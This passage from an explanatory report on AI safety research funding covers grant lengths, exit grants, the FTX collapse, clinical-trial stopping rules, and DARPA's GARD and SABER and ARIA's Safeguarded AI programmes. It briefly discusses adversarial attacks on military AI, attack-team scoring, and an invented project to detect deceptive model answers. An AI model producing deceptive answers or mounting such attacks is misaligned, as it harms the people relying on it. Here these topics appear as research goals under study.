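Open Philanthropy expected the longer commitment and larger budget to let CHAI expand its research and student training. A doctorate in the United States often takes about five years, so a professor with a one-year grant would have to recruit students without knowing who would pay for most of their training. One-year grants would make it easy for a funder to redirect its money, but students could lose their funding before they finished.

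Nonprofits have a similar problem with staff. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire, expand and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, which had struggled after its first control paper to promise anyone a secure job. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received a three-year renewal of $68 million. Such grants help retain people with rare skills, but they also make more jobs depend on the funder's current judgement.

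A long grant can also give researchers some independence. They can report an unwelcome result without worrying about next month's salaries, although they may still worry about renewal. The funders' statements about independence are mostly about having several sources of money. According to Open Philanthropy, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any one source.

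Grantees cannot easily avoid relying on one funder when that funder is so large. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave more than twice the $157 million that the other listed funders gave combined. Some groups must therefore have received more than half their income from it, or had income from outside the list.

A safety research organization can have several funders and still depend mostly on one. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI names several principal supporters for its 2025 commitments, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a three-year grant of $28,675,000 from Coefficient Giving in September 2025. If the commitments came to little more than $30 million, that grant made up about 95% of them.

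More funders don't necessarily make research more independent. The OpenAI Foundation may become the second-largest funder, but its wealth is tied to OpenAI, so groups that study OpenAI's models could come to depend on a funder with a stake in their results. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving tries to avoid a similar conflict by giving its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants stay free of a financial interest in those companies.

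### Exit grants

A funder can end its support gradually with an exit grant, a final grant that gives the recipient time to find other money. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended an exit grant of $1,866,559 for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on research, fieldbuilding and advocacy. According to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, the money was for general support and would last approximately one year.

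Open Philanthropy gave no reason there for stopping, so the decision is not evidence that the centre's research had failed. The centre was still active in 2026, when SFF named it as one of the outside bodies it consults on disputed grants. A group can therefore continue its work after losing its largest funder if other people value that work.

If a funder gives a year's notice before leaving, a group has twice the half-year switching time in the earlier decision rule, so it could change agenda as well as look for donors. The funder pays for another year of work that it may no longer want, but researchers can finish projects that are nearly complete, and the funder can leave with less harm to people it has encouraged. A funder that can leave in an orderly way may also find it easier to act on bad news.

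The same amount of notice may be too short for a much larger group. The Center for AI Safety would have needed about 1.2% of what the other listed funders gave in 2025 to replace its exit grant at the same annual rate. Redwood's new grant is worth at least $35 million a year, or 22% of that amount. If the other funders meet their 2026 forecasts, Redwood's grant would equal about 4% of their giving, which is still a large sum for one organisation to raise in a year. A funder that helps a group grow quickly should therefore plan a longer exit or encourage the group to find other donors before it needs them.

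### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund's grantees had no such notice when the fund collapsed in November 2022. *Longtermist Funders*, a brief overview, describes the loss of a significant planned source of money, which other funders partly replaced. Redwood's missing $6.6 million equaled about a third of the $20.1 million Open Philanthropy had awarded it by then.

Groups that dropped projects because of the collapse were responding to lost money, not to evidence about their research. A promising agenda could lose its staff while a failed one with a different donor continued. These cases, like Superalignment, have no reallocation lag to measure, even if most of a group's effort moved within weeks. Counting them as quick responses to evidence would make the field look more willing to change its mind than it was.

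It can be hard to tell whether a group dropped an agenda for research reasons or for lack of funding. Redwood's leaders give credible research reasons for leaving interpretability, but they began to question it only a month after the collapse. An outsider who knew only the dates and the number of staff could just as easily have blamed the missing grant.

FTX's collapse could help researchers measure how much funding shapes agendas, because its timing had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's work. They could take groups that lost FTX money and similar groups that had other donors, and compare what each studied two years later. If the groups that lost money moved towards Open Philanthropy's stated interests much more often than the others, that would be good evidence that a dominant funder changes what people study. The requests for proposals show only that money and research topics moved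 in the same direction.

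## Fixed terms and stopping rules agreed in advance

When a donor collapses or a grant runs out, research stops on a date unrelated to its results. A group or funder can instead decide, before a project starts, what result would justify continuing it. A complete kill criterion has four parts:

- a result that someone can measure
- a date for measuring it
- a named person who makes the decision
- a default of stopping.

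If a project ends by default, its supporters have to explain why it deserves more time. Otherwise, it continues until someone argues for ending it, and that person has to disappoint colleagues on uncertain evidence. Naming a person to make the decision prevents cases where everyone agrees that a result was poor but nobody has the authority to act. In terms of the decision rule, the group decides how to judge v_old before any bad news arrives, when it has less reason to be generous.

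### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medicine has the most exact stopping rules. A trial that compares two treatments may last for years, and an independent committee usually checks the results at planned times. If one treatment is clearly better, the trial should stop so that patients no longer get the worse one. But each check adds another chance of mistaking luck for a real difference. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that does not exist. If they apply that standard at each of five evenly spaced checks and stop the first time a result meets it, the risk rises to about 14%.

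O'Brien and Fleming (1979), in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials*, solved this with thresholds that start very strict and gradually relax. Let z be the difference between the treatments divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference varies by chance. With five checks, the trial stops at check k if z, ignoring its sign, is at least:

z_k = 2.04 × √(5 / k)

| Check | Share of data collected | Threshold for z | Equivalent p-value |
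|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatments are equally good. The total risk of a false success across all five checks is 5%. The early checks raise the last threshold only slightly above the 1.96 that a trial with a single check would need.

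These thresholds stop a trial because a treatment works. A kill criterion is closer to a futility rule, which stops a trial that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a trial was designed to have a 90% chance of success if the treatment works as well as hoped. It needs a z-score of 1.96 at the end, and halfway through the z-score is 0.5. If the remaining patients respond like the earlier ones, the chance of success is about 4%. If they respond as well as the designers hoped, it is about 51%. The same data can justify stopping or continuing, so the designers should choose the assumption before they see any results. Researchers who expect the next version of their method to work are making the optimistic assumption, often without noticing.

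Frequent checks can also end good projects. If a sound project has a 10% chance of failing each of five independent tests, and any failure ends it, it has only a 59% chance of surviving. A few large tests are therefore better than many small ones.

### A sample criterion for an interpretability project

The following criterion is an invented illustration. It concerns a team that wants to detect deceptive answers from a model's internal activity.

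| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of 1,000 deceptive answers caught, with false alarms on 1% of honest answers, on kinds of question absent from the training data |
| Baseline | The better of a linear probe and a language model that reads the transcript, with the same labelled data and tuning time |
| Margin | At least 5 percentage points above the baseline |
| Date | 30 June 2027 |
| Decision-maker | A named researcher from another team |
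| Default | The project ends, with four weeks to publish the results. One three-month extension is possible if a written case proposes a new test |

The size of the test matters as much as the margin of improvement. If the baseline catches 70% of deceptive answers and the new method catches 75%, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points with 1,000 answers and about 9 points with 200, so the smaller test could not distinguish the 5-point gain from luck.

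Even with 1,000 answers, a method whose true advantage is exactly 5 points would pass only about half the time, while one with an 8-point advantage would pass about 94% of the time. A team that would be satisfied with a 5-point advantage should therefore set a lower margin or use a larger test.

### DARPA's GARD programme

At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, programme managers usually serve for three to five years, and each programme has a planned end. One programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), funded defences against adversarial examples.

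DARPA (2019) announced GARD with the example of an altered stop sign, which Gilmer and colleagues had criticised seven months earlier. But in its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA accepted part of their critique, noting that robustness tests often used simplistic measures with little relevance to security. It required at least one physical-world test in each phase.

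In the call, DARPA planned for 48 months of work and told applicants to assume a start date of 1 December 2019. The first phase would last 12 months and cover defences for a single sensor, such as one camera. The second would last 18 months and extend the work to several sensors. The third, also 18 months, would combine different kinds of sensor and add defences that adapt to an attack. DARPA planned reviews about twice a year, with the main ones near the end of each phase. A government evaluator would run the tests, and no organisation could build both the defences and the system for testing them.

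The two main measures use four accuracy figures. N is the model's accuracy without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack with no defence. M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence, and B is the same with an existing defence:

- share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)
- improvement over the existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P).

DARPA set targets for both measures in every phase.

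| Phase | Share recovered, all types of input | Improvement, images | Improvement, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

Suppose a model's accuracy is 95% without an attack, 5% under attack and 47% with the existing defence. To recover 0.95 of the loss, a new defence must reach 90.5%. But a threefold improvement is impossible, because even a defence that restored all 90 lost points would recover only 90/42, or about 2.1, times as much as the existing one. A threefold improvement is possible only if the existing defence recovers at most a third of the lost accuracy, and a hundredfold improvement only if it recovers at most 1%. The targets for sound and video looked far more ambitious than those for images, but they may partly have reflected how poor the existing defences were.

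The tests also relied entirely on published attacks, and research teams could not use GARD's money to develop new ones. The contractor that built the test system could adapt published attacks to each scenario. But Tramèr and colleagues showed a year later that breaking a defence often takes an attack designed specifically for it, so a defence could meet GARD's targets and still be weak.

DARPA wanted evaluators to interpret a hit or miss on the targets in light of the computing cost, the type of attack and the scenario, and it did not make stopping the default response to a miss. It reserved the right to fund proposals in stages, with options for further work at the end of a phase, so it could stop paying a team between phases. The only firm stopping rule for the whole programme was its end date.

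### What happened to GARD's work

GARD ended roughly on schedule. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024, its final year, and nothing for fiscal 2025. Fiscal 2024 ended in September 2024, about ten months after the originally planned 48 months were up.

DARPA (2021) released a set of tools to the public midway through the programme. DARPA's *GARD* lists the Armory test system, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for attacking and defending models, a dataset of physical patches that fool object detectors, and training material from Google. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, told an audience in 2024 that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but *GARD* does not give the final scores, so outsiders can't tell how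 close these defenses came to DARPA's original targets.

Some of the tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the military adopt AI. Two Six Labs, which developed Armory, began a version for that office in 2023 and expected it to replace the original by the end of the year. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, developers were still adding code to the new version in July 2025. The office's testing project also uses HEART, a selection of tools from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which a Linux Foundation body now maintains. The programme's most reusable work therefore survived its fixed end date, partly because DARPA had arranged for someone else to take it over.

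DARPA later took a different approach, funding a 24-month programme to build a team that attacks military AI systems in realistic exercises. Bastian (2025) presented the programme in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. He argued that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that most academic work ignored physically possible attacks. His argument is close to the 2018 critique.

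GARD's fixed term and the turnover of managers at DARPA made it easier to ask a new question. Hava Siegelmann managed GARD when it began, Bruce Draper had taken over by December 2021, and Bastian led SABER. A new manager has less reason to defend an earlier plan. But Bastian's presentation does not mention GARD, so it is not evidence that GARD's results led to the change.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

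The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, has substantially changed a programme before its end date. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme's original plan, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only after a proof that its risk of causing harm was below a set limit.

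People would first use AI to help write a precise definition of harm and a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid. Another AI system would search for a proof, and a simple program that people could trust would check it. The guarantee would be only as good as the model of the grid, so experts would have to review that model carefully.

The plan had three technical areas: software for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce them, and applications in industry. By the end, ARIA wanted to show that AI could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. It expected theory researchers to change problems as often as every quarter or even every month. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* advertised up to £3.5 million for theory in the first year.

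ARIA set aside £18 million, about 31% of the budget for its *Safeguarded AI* programme, for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine learning. According to the programme's funding page, up to five teams received support for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. The proposals were due on 1 October 2025, and the winner would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027 (ARIA, 2025).

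ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon exist anyway, and that he would probably select no one. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive quickly agreed.

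This is a good reason to stop, because v_old in the decision rule fell when others became likely to do the same work, even though nothing had shown that the method would fail. But Dalrymple also said it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. A kill criterion, such as general-purpose models reaching a certain score at finding proofs before the award, would have made stopping an obvious option. It would also have warned the applicants, who may have spent up to 17.5 team-months on their proposals, although ARIA paid for that time.

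ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications for physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains. Projects from the first round could run to their scheduled end, and a few might receive extensions. The agency said that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if anyone can run a powerful model without going through it.

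In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million to software tools. She had by then replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser, as director. Another reason she gave for the change was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

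The evidence for the change built up over the year before November 2025, and the decision on machine learning came around the October deadline. By May 2026 ARIA had fully funded the work on tools. The reallocation lag was therefore at most about 18 months. The money had not yet gone to anyone, so ARIA could move it without breaking a contract or asking researchers to learn a new subject.

### The case for patience

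The best evidence against strict early targets comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists for five years, lets them choose and change their projects, and usually renews them at least once. Those it does not renew get time to wind down their work. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a specified project over a shorter period, and researchers need results to renew it.

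The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and nearly 400 others who had won prestigious early-career awards. It compared how each group's output changed over time, giving more weight to the award winners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI group. It estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%.

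HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment, and their topics changed more. We would expect both more hits and more failures if patient funding encourages people to take risks.

The study cannot isolate the effect of a longer horizon. HHMI chose its scientists, and its judges may have seen promise that earlier publications did not reveal. The appointments also came with more money and prestige, and prestige alone can attract citations. The study covers scientists who had already done excellent work, so the result may not apply to an average team.

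Even so, the study raises a serious objection to kill criteria. People who know their project will be continued or stopped in a year, depending on whether it meets a target, will choose a project that can meet it. The criterion therefore affects what people start as well as what they stop, and nobody can count the ambitious projects they never proposed. A funder could see that most projects met their targets and conclude that its system was working well, even though the best ideas had gone elsewhere.

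However, HHMI appointments have fixed terms and can end after a review. HHMI scientists can also drop a failing project without losing their funding, which is harder under standard project grants. The study therefore supports long-term funding for people more than long commitments to projects. A funder could offer a researcher five years of salary while expecting them to stop any project that misses a six-month target.

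### Stopping failures early and keeping slow successes

A simple example shows what a funder loses by stopping projects early. Suppose the funder starts 100 projects, of which 10 succeed after two years, 10 succeed after five years and 80 never succeed. Each project costs one unit a year and ends when it succeeds. The funder can stop all unsuccessful projects after either two years or five.

| Policy | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
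|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after two years | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait for five years | 470 | 20 | 23.5 |
| Review after two years and keep the most promising | 239 | 15 | 15.9 |

If all successes are equally valuable and there are plenty of new projects to fund, stopping after two years is better than waiting. Waiting becomes better if a slow success is worth at least 1.35 times as much as a fast one. The HHMI results make a ratio that high plausible for basic science, but they don't measure it.

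The last row shows a review that is assumed to keep half of the slow successes and a tenth of the failures. Even this imperfect review does much better than either simple rule. A kill criterion for an ambitious project should therefore test for an early sign of progress instead of requiring the final result. For example, a theory project might have to prove a special case within a year, or explain a result that existing theories cannot.

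Which projects to accept also depends on how much useful time is left. A success that takes five years is useless to someone who expects advanced AI within three, while someone who expects it in 15 years should accept more slow projects.

### How criteria fail

A target can be too low from the start. SABER measures its attack team against the team's own first experiment, held after one month, and requires a 20% improvement by month six. A team that barely prepared for the first experiment will find this much easier than one that began well. A weak first experiment would not lower a target based on an outside baseline or the best result from an earlier programme.

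A team can also meet a target without achieving what the funder wanted. SABER's score is:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the performance that the target system retains under attack, and T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack. The weights θ add up to one. If all three weights are equal and P, T and C are each 0.6, R is about 1.67. Halving only the cost raises R to 2, a 20% improvement, although the attack does no more damage. Cheaper attacks have some value, but a funder that mainly wants to know how much damage is possible should set a separate minimum for P.

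Similarly, the scores of Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders improved while their practical value remained unclear. DARPA warned in the GARD call that a team could game one of its secondary measures by pairing a weak defence with a weak attack. Using several measures makes this harder, but it also gives evaluators more room to excuse a poor result.

Funders can also change their targets when the deadline arrives, and vague conditions make this easy. Open Philanthropy's 2016 conditions for renewing its support for MIRI were so broad that almost any good news could satisfy them. A change is easier to trust if the funder reports the result against the old target before explaining the new one. ARIA partly did this by keeping its original plan online beside the revised one and giving reasons for each change. In the new plan, however, ARIA promises to keep "recalibrating what counts as the new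 ambitious frontier". That is sensible when AI is improving quickly, but it will make it harder to say in 2027 that the programme fell short.

### Criteria that AI safety groups have published

No AI safety group or funder appears to have published a complete kill criterion in 2025 or 2026 and then reported a decision based on it. Some have published parts of one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team sets time limits for exploratory projects but does not seem to have reported how many projects they have stopped. Anthropic aims to detect most model problems by 2027, but the goal has no exact measure of success and no rule that work stops by default if the goal is missed.

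ARIA has so far kept to its programme's end date, but it made its largest cut without a published criterion. Ammann leaves open whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027. ARIA could decide what the eight cybersecurity projects would have to prove, about which software and at what cost, before it funds more of the same work.
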